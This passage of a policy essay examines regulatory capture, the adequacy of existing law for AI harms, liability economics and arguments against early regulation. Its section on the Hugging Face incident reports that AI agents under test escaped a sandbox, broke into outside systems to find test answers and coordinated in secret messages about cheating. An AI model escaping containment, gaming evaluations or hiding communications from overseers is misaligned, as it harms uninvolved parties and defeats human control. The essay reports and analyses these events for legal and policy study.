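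Andreessen concludes that regulation will produce a cartel, even if the Baptists' fears are sound. His four premises are all empirical. Hardly anyone disputes that many advocates are sincere. Whether company heads would profit depends on the details of the rule, since an exemption for small companies would remove much of the gain. Whether they are seeking that profit has to be judged from what they have asked for.

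He cites the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed after the financial crisis, as evidence that bootleggers usually win. He says reformers wanted to break up banks that were "too big to fail", but the big banks co-opted the bill and are now much larger than in 2008. In *The Precautionary Empire*, an essay for the same venture firm, McCune (2025) adds that more than a thousand community banks have closed since the act passed.

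Neither fact shows what the act caused. Some of the big banks' growth came from mergers during the crisis, two years before the act, when JPMorgan Chase took over Bear Stearns and Washington Mutual. Small banks had been disappearing since the 1980s. Even if the act did speed up their decline, Andreessen would still need to show that the big banks obtained the provisions that did so. Yandle's scrubber rule is better evidence of capture, because its odd design is hard to explain without the interests that gained from it.

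Andreessen also counts some apparent Baptists as bootleggers, because universities, think tanks or activist groups pay them to study AI risk. The critic Alan Jacobs, in notes on the essay, objects that one of Andreessen's examples is a project by researchers who already worked at Stanford and who found benefits as well as dangers. A salary may well bias a researcher toward alarm, but it doesn't give the researcher a reason to want startups kept out of the market. Yandle's bootleggers preferred one kind of rule over another because they wanted to keep competitors out.

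A likely cartel justifies opposing regulation only if a captured rule would be worse than no rule. That depends partly on how much competition is worth giving up to reduce the risk of a disaster. Andreessen mostly avoids the question by denying the danger. He grants that impugning people's motives isn't enough, then argues that AI is mathematics and code, that it has no goals, and that believers in catastrophe offer no testable hypothesis. If he is right, rules against catastrophe are pointless whether or not anyone captures them. But if he is wrong, his position rests on the capture argument alone, and he never compares the harm from a cartel with the harm the rules might prevent.

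### Ball's case against a central regulator

Dean Ball, then a fellow at the free-market Mercatus Center, accepts that frontier models could enable grave harm and that their developers should do more to prevent it. But in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he opposes giving the job to a single government agency.

Ball expects some capture by AI companies even without corruption, because officials tend to defer to them in such a technical field. But he also writes that technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely" to lobby for barriers against competitors in recent decades. They have more often exploited existing rules, as Amazon did with antitrust law. This claim is awkward for Andreessen's side because Ball shares much of its suspicion of regulators.

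Ball worries more about the groups whose work AI threatens, including lawyers, doctors, teachers, banks and media companies. A central regulator would give them all a single place to lobby to slow AI down or make it less useful. For example, they might demand that a licensed professional review any AI output that competes with the profession's work. Ball thinks such conflicts between consumers and special interests are political, and that legislatures should settle them openly.

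The prediction fits Stigler's work on occupational licensing, and it describes a form of capture missing from the dispute between startups and large developers. But it isn't clear that legislatures would resist the professions any better than an agency would, since professions have members in every district and money for campaigns. Ball's example of a professional-review requirement comes from a bill in the Nevada Senate. He concedes that these pressures will arise under any approach, and argues only that a central regulator makes them worse.

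He also objects on practical grounds that agencies adopt new technology slowly, that Congress often underfunds them, and that companies may hesitate to share sensitive safety information with a body that could use it against them.

Ball proposes that private bodies do most of the regulating instead. A legislature would create a commission to license these bodies, and a developer could choose one and voluntarily agree to meet its standards and undergo a yearly audit. In return, nobody could sue a certified developer in tort over harm from a customer's misuse of its models. The developer would lose this protection if it behaved recklessly or deceitfully or stopped complying. The commission could also revoke a negligent private body's license, which would end the protection for every developer that body had certified.

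The idea develops a proposal in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020). Ball discloses that Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which Ball's scheme would cover.

### Whether private regulators would resist capture

Before the 2008 crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate the banks' own bonds, so the agencies had a reason to be generous. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, see a similar problem in the outside evaluation of AI models. Ball's private bodies could face it too, because developers would choose among the bodies, and he expects the bodies to compete partly on cost. The frontier industry is also small. If six developers divided evenly among three bodies, each body would have two clients and could lose half its business by being strict with one of them.

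Ball's main safeguard is the shared penalty, which gives a developer a reason to avoid a lax body. Its strength depends on how likely developers think the commission is to revoke a license, and a commission that almost never does so would not deter them. Suppose a lax body saves a developer $20 million a year, and a year of legal protection is worth $200 million. The developer will still prefer the lax body unless choosing it raises the yearly chance of losing protection by more than 10 percentage points (20 ÷ 200).

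The commission may hesitate to revoke a private body's license because the penalty is so severe. If that body had certified most of the leading developers, revocation would expose all of them to lawsuits at once, including those that had done nothing wrong. Developers might then choose the same body because they expect the commission to leave its license in place, much as a bank may take more risks if it expects a rescue.

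Ball also suggests requiring staff to sell their shares in AI companies, keeping people with recent industry experience off the boards, and capping the proportion of staff who have such experience. These measures would reduce personal conflicts of interest but not the body's need for clients. *Both eyes open* argues that many private regulators with overlapping duties would be harder to capture than one public agency, but it neither models capture nor claims to solve it, so the advantage of competition is still a conjecture.

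The industry would itself want the protection from lawsuits. If a certificate were easy to get, the scheme would mainly relieve developers of liability, which would be a form of corrosive capture. If it were expensive, it would protect large developers but leave startups that could not afford it open to lawsuits, creating a barrier to entry. Ball hopes that some bodies would specialize in startups or open-weight models, which would reduce this second problem if they had enough customers to support them.

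### Capture that prevents or weakens regulation

In *AI regulation* (2025), Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold treat regulation as a contest that companies can also win by having no rules at all. In their model, as summarized in ProMarket, a government first decides whether to regulate. Companies then comply or evade, and the government decides whether to pursue or tolerate the evaders. Companies can also leave the country. Industry influence can stop a rule at the start or weaken its enforcement later. The scholars say technology companies captured Ireland's privacy regulator to block enforcement of European data-protection law.

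Governments also compete for AI investment, which lets companies play them off against one another. Lancieri and his coauthors expect national rules to diverge on the issues governments care most about, such as training data. They also fear that countries might converge on weak rules because companies push for them everywhere.

The model does not show that a permissive government is captured. The scholars note that a government may also decline to regulate because it thinks the harm is small or enforcement is too expensive. They describe Trump's January 2025 order on AI as aligning American policy with the industry's commercial interests. That may be true, but it does not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard, which requires evidence that the public interest called for a different policy and that the industry brought about the change.

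Yew and Judge argue that safety work itself can help companies avoid oversight. They build on the legal scholar Tim Wu's 2003 observation that software can reduce the burden a law places on the people it binds. Synthetic data, for example, may fall outside privacy laws that cover information collected from real people. Safety work can also influence rules that don't exist yet. Companies describe their tests of dangerous capabilities as rigorous enough to support voluntary commitments but too immature to support binding law. Anthropic made the second point about SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor later vetoed, calling the young science of testing a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

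Yew and Judge describe what these practices can do and accept that the same tools may protect people, so their examples don't establish the intent that Carpenter and Moss require. Anthropic may also have been right, since a law that relies on unreliable tests could ban safe models and approve dangerous ones. Venture investors make nearly the same argument when they say that AI is too young to regulate, so anyone who finds it suspicious from a frontier developer has equal reason to suspect the investors.

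In 2021, Google asked the European Union to exempt open-source software from its AI Act, arguing that such software was important to innovation, and the final act exempted much of it. Yew and Judge see this as companies using a popular cause to escape regulation, while Andreessen Horowitz sees regulation as a threat to open-source development. Both views can be accurate, because an exemption that helps startups can also help Google.

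Andreessen's theory and Yew and Judge's theory often concern the same companies but predict different behavior. A company seeking an entry barrier should ask for licensing, or for duties that also bind small developers, while a company avoiding oversight should prefer voluntary standards, exemptions and protection from lawsuits. Some companies may want a mixture, such as a mild national law that displaces stricter state laws but still burdens newcomers.

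### What a motive can show about a policy

A company's motive affects how much its testimony is worth. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that some danger is real, and then hears an AI company ask for a rule against it. If companies would make this request 90% of the time when the danger was real and 30% of the time when it wasn't, Bayes' rule raises the estimate to 43%:

(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 0.43

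The observer then learns that the rule would shut out the company's rivals, and decides there was a 90% chance the company would ask for it whether or not the danger was real. The request is therefore no longer evidence of danger, and the estimate returns to 20%. It doesn't fall below 20%, because a motive to exaggerate a danger isn't evidence that the danger is absent. Likewise, an investor's assurance that AI is safe isn't evidence of safety if the investor would have given it whether or not it was true.

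A rule can also benefit both the public and the companies it binds. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2026), in *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*, model a developer that builds a general-purpose system and a specialist firm that adapts it, for example for use in hospitals. Both spend money on safety, and each would like the other to spend more. Well-designed minimum standards make the final product safer and can leave both firms better off. In an earlier version of the paper (2025), the standards do this by acting as a commitment, so each firm can invest in safety knowing that the other must do so too. A company could therefore lobby purely out of self-interest for a rule that also benefits the public.

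Laufer and colleagues also find that a weak standard that binds only the specialist can make the product less safe. The developer moves first and knows the specialist will have to meet the minimum anyway, so it spends less on safety. This is a problem for McCune's position that new rules should cover AI's use, not its development. The result comes from a stylized model and concerns badly set standards, so it does not count against every rule on use.

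Critics argue more persuasively that, even if some rule would be justified, companies will shape the contents of the one Congress passes. This is a fair objection to comparing an ideal regulator with an imperfect market. But companies that could distort a safety law could also weaken existing laws or their enforcement, so the realistic choice is between policies that interested parties have influenced to different degrees.

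*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) lists the risk of capture as a reason to consider ex ante rules, because large companies may gain enough political power to weaken later remedies. Critics who fear capture usually recommend waiting, but the companies they distrust may grow in the meantime.

### Designing rules that are harder to capture

Exempting small companies is the most direct remedy for entry-barrier capture. Ball replies that as computing gets cheaper, a threshold fixed at today's frontier will come to cover ordinary startups. A threshold can also miss new methods. Many early thresholds would not have covered "reasoning" models, which were plainly at the frontier but get much of their ability from extra training after the main training run. Ball would regulate the leading companies as a whole instead of individual models. This would handle technical change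 better, but officials would deal with the same few companies year after year, and he admits that it would need protection against capture.

Officials who understand the technology depend less on companies. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* recommends building expertise in government and civil society, funding independent AI research, tightening transparency and ethics requirements, and giving civil society groups more access. Ball doubts that Congress would pay for enough expertise. He cites the Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips, which had bipartisan support but too little money and outdated computer systems. He concedes that the American and British AI safety institutes recruited capable people despite government pay.

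Regulators must also decide how much discretion to keep. Under one approach, each developer submits a safety case, a structured argument that its system is safe enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) notes that this approach is more flexible than specific rules, which may go out of date and give developers no reason to do more than they require. But judging a safety case is subjective, which makes it easier for regulators to favor a company, and regulators who don't have to write their own standards may never learn how. Specific rules are easier for outsiders to check, although companies may find loopholes in them.

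At least one of the critics' remedies would increase the risk of capture. McCune asks that every regulatory body dealing with new technology include people who have helped build companies. These members would bring useful knowledge, but also the industry's outlook, which is how Kwak's cultural capture works.

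## Legal analysis: whether existing law is enough for AI

Critics who expect companies to capture any new AI law still need a way to deal with harm, and most of them rely on existing laws. Courts already punish fraud, discrimination, computer break-ins and the sale of dangerous products, usually regardless of the tool used. Most of these laws are older than the AI companies, which therefore had little chance to shape them.

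### The case for existing law

In his 1996 lecture "Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse", federal appeals judge Frank Easterbrook told a conference on internet law that the field was hardly a subject. He noted that many court cases concern horse sales, horse kicks and prizes at horse shows, but said a course that collected them would teach students little, because judges decide them all by general principles of contract and tort (the law of civil wrongs). He also warned against basing laws on lawyers' predictions about new technology, because he thought those predictions were usually false.

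Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, applies similar reasoning to AI in *Law Proofing the Future*. He argues that regulators who write rules in advance have to guess how the technology will develop, while a court hearing a case after an injury can learn what the technology did and what precautions were available. Dickinson adds that federal rulemaking has become so slow and legally risky that agencies often rely instead on guidance and informal enforcement, which are harder for the public to check. He accepts that law must sometimes change, but wants changes to be "rare, modest, and general".

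Andreessen Horowitz's version is "regulate use, do not regulate development". In the firm's podcast *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*, Perault complained that people hear this as "do not regulate". He would let lawmakers act against anyone who uses AI to violate consumer-protection, civil-rights or criminal law. He also offered a financial reason to believe him, saying that the firm's funds run for ten years and would suffer if scams and unsafe products turned people against AI. That gives the firm a reason to oppose harms that damage the market, but not necessarily harms to strangers that leave the market intact.

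Officials sometimes tell Perault not to worry about a proposed framework because it would cover only three to seven companies. This does not reassure him, because he wants many more companies to compete at the frontier.

Relying on lawsuits should also make it harder for established companies to use regulation to keep out competitors. A mandatory audit that costs $10 million burdens a startup before it has hurt anyone, whereas liability falls mostly on companies that cause harm. Companies would find it harder to win over hundreds of judges and juries than a single agency. But a large company can afford to defend a lawsuit more easily than a startup can, and companies can lobby legislatures for caps on damages or immunity from suit.

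The Trump administration has taken much the same position. Jay Clayton, who chairs its Super Intelligence Force, has argued that consumer-protection and product-liability laws can address harm from AI (Asianet Newsable, *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*). The task force plans to base standards for developers on existing civil and criminal law, though legal experts warn that product-liability and anti-hacking laws were not written with AI models in mind (The News International, *Scott Kupor reveals how the 'Super Intelligence' task force will push AI*).

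The critics claim that existing law is enough, and that law should govern how people use AI and leave its development alone. These claims need not go together, because existing law covers development to some extent. For example, a chemical company whose experiment poisons the neighbors can be liable even if it never sells the chemical.

### Fraud, discrimination and defective products

| Law | Who can bring a case | Usual remedies |
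|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Victims, prosecutors | Damages, fines, prison |
| Consumer protection | Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general, consumers under many state laws | Orders to change conduct, sometimes refunds or penalties |
| Civil rights | People who suffered discrimination, federal and state agencies | Back pay, damages, orders to change practices |
| Negligence and product liability | People who suffered injury or property damage | Damages |
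| Computer crime | Prosecutors, victims with large enough losses | Prison, fines, damages, injunctions |
| Public nuisance | Mainly state and local governments | Orders to stop the conduct or repair its effects |

Fraud law works well when a person lies about AI or uses it to lie. In April 2025 federal prosecutors, who needed no AI statute, charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate, with telling investors that AI completed purchases when workers in the Philippines were doing it by hand. Someone swindled with a cloned voice also has a good legal claim, but has to find the swindler, who may be abroad or have spent the money. The developer of the voice software usually escapes liability because fraud requires knowing deception.

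Consumer-protection law reaches further because the government doesn't have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone. The FTC can also act against a practice that is unfair but not deceptive, meaning one that causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. States have similar laws. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI, and Altman personally, for negligence and for unfair and deceptive practices (SiliconANGLE, 2026). By November at least eight more states had sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT poses as a compassionate friend, gives dangerous medical advice and has coached people to kill themselves or others, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI says it has built protections for children into the product.

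The FTC's remedies are weaker than its broad authority suggests. It usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of the ban on unfair and deceptive practices, and the Supreme Court made refunds harder to obtain in 2021. Consumers cannot sue under the FTC Act. Repeat violations can lead to large fines. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for breaking an earlier FTC order.

Civil-rights law bans discrimination in hiring, lending and housing, whether a manager or a program makes the decision. Derek Mobley sued Workday, saying that more than a hundred employers had rejected him through its software. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let his age-discrimination claim go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. The ruling showed that an old statute could apply to a software supplier as well as the employers who use the software, though it did not decide whether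 Workday had discriminated. Most rejected applicants never learn that software screened them out, so many will not know they have a claim.

A president can also weaken existing law without repealing it. In April 2025 Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases, in which a neutral practice harms one group more than another. Many complaints about biased algorithms take this form. Applicants can still sue, but without the government's help. Perault cannot guarantee the vigorous enforcement his plan depends on.

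Injured people seek damages mainly through product liability and negligence claims. Sacks relies on product liability to keep developers careful. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed her product liability claims to proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas in its output. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed that distinction. The News International reported that Character.AI has since filed for bankruptcy and agreed to a $20 million asset sale. Bankruptcy normally halts lawsuits, and people with claims for damages share what remains after secured lenders collect.

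Developers are harder to hold liable for harm that a user causes on purpose. Seven families have sued OpenAI over a mass shooting at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, alleging that the shooter had troubling conversations with ChatGPT beforehand. The province has also sued, over the company's alleged failure to report violent activity on the service. Courts will have to decide how far a developer must anticipate a user's crime and what it should do when it sees warning signs.

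People also generally cannot recover purely economic losses through negligence or product liability claims. If a faulty AI system shut down a payment network for a day, shops that lost sales but suffered no physical damage would probably get nothing in tort from the developer.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The break-in happened during OpenAI's own test of how well the models could hack, for which it had weakened the safeguards that normally stop them from hacking. The test ran in a sandbox, an environment that was supposed to be isolated. According to Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026), the models exploited a flaw in the sandbox's one link to the outside on July 9 and reached the internet, then entered Hugging Face's systems two days later. They were looking for the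 answers to the test. Several hundred agents took part and exchanged more than 70,000 secret messages about how to cheat, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026).

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16. It had reconstructed more than 17,000 events but could not tell whose model was responsible until OpenAI came forward on July 21. Anthropic then searched its test records and found that its models had broken into the systems of three organizations, two of which had not noticed.

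#### Computer-crime law

The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, covers people who intentionally access a computer without authorization. Justice Department policy requires prosecutors to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face without anyone at the company telling them to. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Leonard Bailey, a former head of the department's cybersecurity unit, saying he would not look to the act as it stands. The law professor Paul Ohm told the Senate that reports on the incident would read like an indictment if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee."

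Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who advises on AI, told Johnson that only the first company to suffer such an escape could plausibly say it didn't know. Repeated incidents would strengthen a case for negligence, but they may not be enough under the hacking statute, since a company that knows escapes sometimes happen may still not intend any particular break-in. The clause on reckless damage that Mondaq cites doesn't remove this difficulty, because it applies only after an intentional, unauthorized access. Victims can sue under the statute for some losses, but not over negligently designed software.

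Security experts complained for years that the hacking statute was too broad, and *Law Proofing the Future* uses it as a case study of the dangers of technology-specific law. The statute may, however, be too narrow for this incident. Dickinson could take that as further evidence that such laws become outdated. But anyone who relies on existing law has to rely on this statute too, and Congress would have to amend it to cover a break-in that nobody intended.

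#### Employers, employees and reasonable care

If an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal test, OpenAI would have been liable no matter how carefully it had hired and trained that person. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, writes in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?* that this rule does not apply to an AI model because a model is not an employee or a legal person. He doubts that treating models like employees would solve the whole problem. Employers are liable for misconduct in the course of assigned work, which would probably cover the Hugging Face attack, since the models were pursuing a high test score. The rule would probably not cover a model that pursued a goal of its own that it picked up in training, which is the failure that worries many safety researchers most.

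Hugging Face could sue for negligence, but would have to show what reasonable care required. OpenAI had trained its models not to behave this way and had isolated the test. Weakening the safeguards looks careless in hindsight, but the company did it to learn what the models could do without them. Even developers cannot verify whether a model is safe, and the defendant holds most of the evidence. The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* reports that the law professor Ryan Calo expects later cases to be easier, because a company can hardly call such an incident unforeseeable once it has happened.

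Weil wants courts to apply strict liability to AI, as they do to blasting with explosives or keeping wild animals. People who do these things must pay for the kind of harm that makes the activity dangerous, even if they took every reasonable precaution. Plaintiffs would therefore not have to prove a lack of reasonable care. Judges would be extending existing doctrine, much as Dickinson would like the law to develop, but few startups would welcome this extension.

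#### Who sues when the victim does not

Hugging Face's chief executive said on July 31 that the company would not sue for now, and in September Nvidia announced an agreement to buy it. On September 29, a nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI, seeking a court order to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's computers. California's unfair-competition law requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property, and the group argues that it qualifies because it had to divert resources to educating the public about the attack. The state's supreme court accepted a similar theory in 2023 from a doctors' association fighting an insurer's policy. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

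The nonprofit's complaint relies partly on a recent AI law, though a short and general one. The California statute, in effect since January 2026, stops a defendant from arguing that an AI autonomously caused the harm. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that it covers anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the AI. The statute removes one defense but does not create liability, and the state's hacking law still requires knowing access.

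California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. He calls its development practices a public nuisance and its safety promises deceptive, and wants a judge to order changes and take away its profits from the risky conduct. Bonta said the Hugging Face hack was "only one of 80 known incidents" (AFP, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI replied that he had singled it out for a problem that every major lab has found.

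A nuisance suit does not require a victim who is willing to sue, and it can be brought over a danger before the worst harm occurs. But judges disagree about how broadly the doctrine applies. Oklahoma won $465 million from Johnson & Johnson over opioids on a nuisance theory, and the state's supreme court reversed the judgment in 2021.

The incident is a serious problem for the rule that government should regulate the use of AI but not its development. Perault's examples all involve a person who uses AI to break a law. Here the damage happened during development, and perhaps no person broke the hacking law. If testing the models counts as OpenAI "using" them, the rule would allow the government to regulate testing, which is a large part of development.

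### Shavell on lawsuits and safety rules

The economist Steven Shavell compared lawsuits with safety regulation in his 1984 article "Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety". One argument for lawsuits is that companies often know more than the government about their own risks and precautions. Another is that lawsuits cost nothing to administer when no accident happens. But a company will take too little care if it cannot pay for all the harm it might do, or if victims are unlikely to sue successfully, for example because the harm is spread thinly, appears years later or is hard to trace.

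A simple version of the model shows how these weaknesses work. A firm spends x on safety, which leaves a probability p(x) of an accident that does harm H. The firm has assets A, and the probability that it has to pay after an accident is q. Society wants the lowest total cost of precautions and accidents:

x + p(x)·H

The firm wants the lowest cost to itself. It can never pay more than it has, so it minimizes

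x + q·p(x)·min(H, A)

The two goals match only if the firm is certain to pay and can afford to cover the full harm. If q is below 1, or A is below H, the firm will generally spend too little on safety.

Suppose a $100 million precaution would cut the chance of a $50 billion harm from 1% to 0.5%. Expected harm would fall from $500 million to $250 million, so the precaution is worthwhile for society. But a firm with $5 billion in assets can lose only those assets. Its expected liability would fall from $50 million to $25 million, which is too little to justify the precaution if the firm cares only about profit.

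Larger firms have more to lose, but a weak legal claim can undo that advantage:

| Firm's assets | Saving if it is certain to pay | Saving if it has a 50% chance of paying |
|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $25 million | $12.5 million |
| $20 billion | $100 million | $50 million |
| $50 billion or more | $250 million | $125 million |

A firm that is certain to pay damages takes the precaution if it has at least $20 billion. If victims win only half the time, it needs $40 billion. If they win less than 40% of the time, no firm takes the precaution, however rich. Each gap in the law that the Hugging Face case exposed lowers the chance that a firm pays, so it matters even for the largest companies.

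Shavell's argument is awkward for advocates of little tech because startups, which have the strongest case for exemption from safety rules, also have the fewest assets to lose in a lawsuit. Their case is strongest because compliance would cost them the largest share of revenue. A venture fund that put $5 million into a startup loses at most $5 million if the startup causes a $50 billion disaster, yet it shares fully in the profits if nothing goes wrong. For now, few startups can build a model capable of that much harm, but more may be able to as computing gets cheaper and open-weight models improve.

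Shavell thought a combination of regulation and lawsuits was often best, rather than regulation alone, because regulators make mistakes too. The government can require basic precautions that firms would otherwise skip, and the threat of lawsuits can push firms to do more than the minimum. On this reasoning, a federal law that set a weak standard and displaced state tort claims could leave the public less protected than before.

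### Insurance, reputation and market discipline

Insurance can in principle fix the problem of firms that cannot pay. Ignoring the insurer's own costs and profit, a policy covering the whole $50 billion would cost about $500 million a year without the precaution and $250 million with it, so an insured firm would spend the $100 million on the precaution. But the firm would not buy such a policy voluntarily, because its own expected loss is only $50 million.

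Weil would therefore make insurance compulsory from the time a company first uses a model internally, or even earlier. That requirement would itself be an ex ante rule on development. For a risk as large as the one in the example, the premium would be a much higher barrier to entry than a $10 million audit, although a startup whose models posed little danger should pay little. Weil also warns that some AI risks may be uninsurable because they are too large, or because one failure could hit many policyholders at once.

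For those risks he proposes punitive damages after smaller accidents. Suppose the same $100 million precaution also cuts the chance of a minor accident from 10% to 5%. The firm's expected savings still fall $75 million short of the precaution's cost. A court could close the gap by charging the firm $1.5 billion in punitive damages for each minor accident (75 ÷ 0.05), which the firm could pay. But courts usually reserve punitive damages for conduct worse than negligence, and the Supreme Court has said they should rarely exceed nine times the victim's actual loss. Under that guideline, even a $20 million loss would justify only about $180 million.

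Reputation adds some pressure where the law is weak, since customers can leave a careless company without proving anything in court. It is less of a deterrent against the largest disasters, because a firm's market value already includes the future business that a ruined reputation would destroy. A firm worth $5 billion can therefore lose only $5 billion. Reputation also works only if customers learn what happened. Two of the three organizations that Anthropic's models entered would have had nothing to complain about publicly if Anthropic had not disclosed the incidents, and Hugging Face could not name its attacker.

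Business customers have begun to protect themselves. Large American banks are restricting outside AI agents' access to customer accounts, according to a Reuters report relayed in 24 Chasa's *Аризона разследва OpenAI заради опасения от атаки на техни ботове срещу банки*. The same article reports that Arizona has opened a criminal investigation, which may not lead to charges, into OpenAI and other AI companies over apparent intrusions into banks by uncontrolled agents. A bank can limit its exposure to agents it knows about, but Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test and so had no chance to opt out.

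### The federal response up to December 2026

The FTC confirmed on September 30 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). The investigation began in the summer. On October 14 the commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena, for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). By early December the FTC had announced no violation or penalty.

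The FTC's easiest case would probably be deception, if it could show that a company had misled customers about safety. An unfairness case over the July attack would be harder, because the attack hit another company's systems and not OpenAI's customers. If the FTC brings a case, it may well settle for a consent order, which often lasts twenty years and can require regular outside audits. Existing law would then impose duties much like those in the safety bills that critics oppose, but only on the companies under the order, and officials would have negotiated those duties with the companies in private. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, says he is wary of new regulation that would protect large companies from competition.

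Ferguson is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, which is considering whether and how existing liability law can hold AI companies accountable, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The task force has 120 days from October 4, or until about February 1, 2027, to make recommendations. By early December it had not published a conclusion on liability. Reuters reported that the task force's December 3 meeting with AI companies produced deadlines for the voluntary accord. The Justice Department has set up its own task force, whose duties include writing guidance on prosecuting unlawful conduct involving AI, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

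Clayton has stated the desired result more confidently than the case law supports. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said of AI that hacks websites, as quoted in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The task force is also considering whether to make AI developers report incidents. Existing liability law imposes no general duty to report them, yet victims often cannot sue without the information such reports would contain.

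Some members of Congress want to change liability law. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act in October, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Bills in Rhode Island and New York would make a developer liable when its AI system does something that would be a tort if a human did it, provided no user or other company intended the conduct or was negligent.

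None of these proposals depends on a license or a new agency, so they keep much of what the critics like about lawsuits, but they assume that existing law is not enough. The Hawley–Murphy bill would make developers liable for failing to adopt reasonable safeguards if they knew or should have known that an agent could hack. Courts would decide what counts as reasonable, including for a model that a company is still testing.

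## Historical cases: whether early regulation harms a young technology

Critics who concede that existing law has gaps can still argue that Congress should wait to fill them. The argument that it is "too early to regulate" usually combines three claims: that the harms are still speculative, that lawmakers who barely understand a technology will aim their rules at the wrong thing, and that early rules lock in a market's structure before competition has settled it, usually in favor of existing firms. These claims need different evidence. Showing that a harm has occurred rebuts the first claim but not the second, because rules on a fast-changing technology can still miss their target.

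### The Collingridge dilemma

Waiting to regulate also has drawbacks. David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University in Britain, argued in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology* that early in a technology's life, "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Technology Liberation Front, *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism*, 2018). By the time the harm is plain, factories, jobs and habits depend on the technology, and a government can no longer easily change its course.

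The UCLA Law Review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* compares this dilemma with about four decades of experience and rejects its most pessimistic version. Regulators usually started late but caught up, as with cars, when millions of polluting vehicles were already on the road. They did best when a new product caused a familiar kind of harm, such as a new engine emitting known pollutants. They had more trouble with newly discovered kinds of harm, such as refrigerants' damage to the ozone layer, and with technologies too loosely defined to treat as one thing. The article puts AI in this last group and warns that rules on such technologies tend to cover too much or too little.

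That supports the critics' worry about badly aimed rules, at least for laws that regulate "AI" as a whole. It supports their case less where AI causes harm that lawmakers already understand, such as computer break-ins.

### Permissionless innovation

In *Permissionless Innovation* (2016), a book from the free-market Mercatus Center, Adam Thierer makes the best-known case for waiting to regulate. He argues that people should be free to try new technologies and business models by default, and that anyone who wants to restrict them should bear the burden of proof. The opposing view, the precautionary principle, is that an invention should be held back until its developers show that it is harmless.

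Thierer stresses that nobody sees the benefits a restriction prevents. In 1982 an MIT handbook told students that it was illegal to use the ARPAnet, the internet's government-run predecessor, for commercial profit. The officials behind that rule probably could not imagine the benefits that commercial use would bring.

He accepts precaution against harm that is tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic, and gives uranium and bazookas as examples. A table in the book adds that the harm should be highly probable. A 1% chance of a $50 billion disaster has an expected cost of $500 million, ten times that of a 50% chance of a $100 million accident, yet the disaster would fail the probability test. Waiting until harm is immediate also raises Collingridge's problem, since changing course may be expensive by that point.

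Thierer complains that scholars who invoke the Collingridge dilemma treat preemptive control as the obvious answer and seldom say what rules they would write. Collingridge himself advised governments instead to prefer choices that would be easy to correct if they proved wrong, because forecasts are unreliable. His advice counts against both rigid early rules and letting a technology become entrenched with no rules.

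Thierer concedes in *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything?* (Technology Liberation Front, 2017) that neither camp has an agreed definition of technological harm. The choice of default therefore matters a great deal, and Dotson objects in *Technological Determinism and Permissionless Innovation as Technocratic Governing Mentalities* (2015) that making permissionless innovation the default hinders democratic control over technology.

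### Horowitz and the early car

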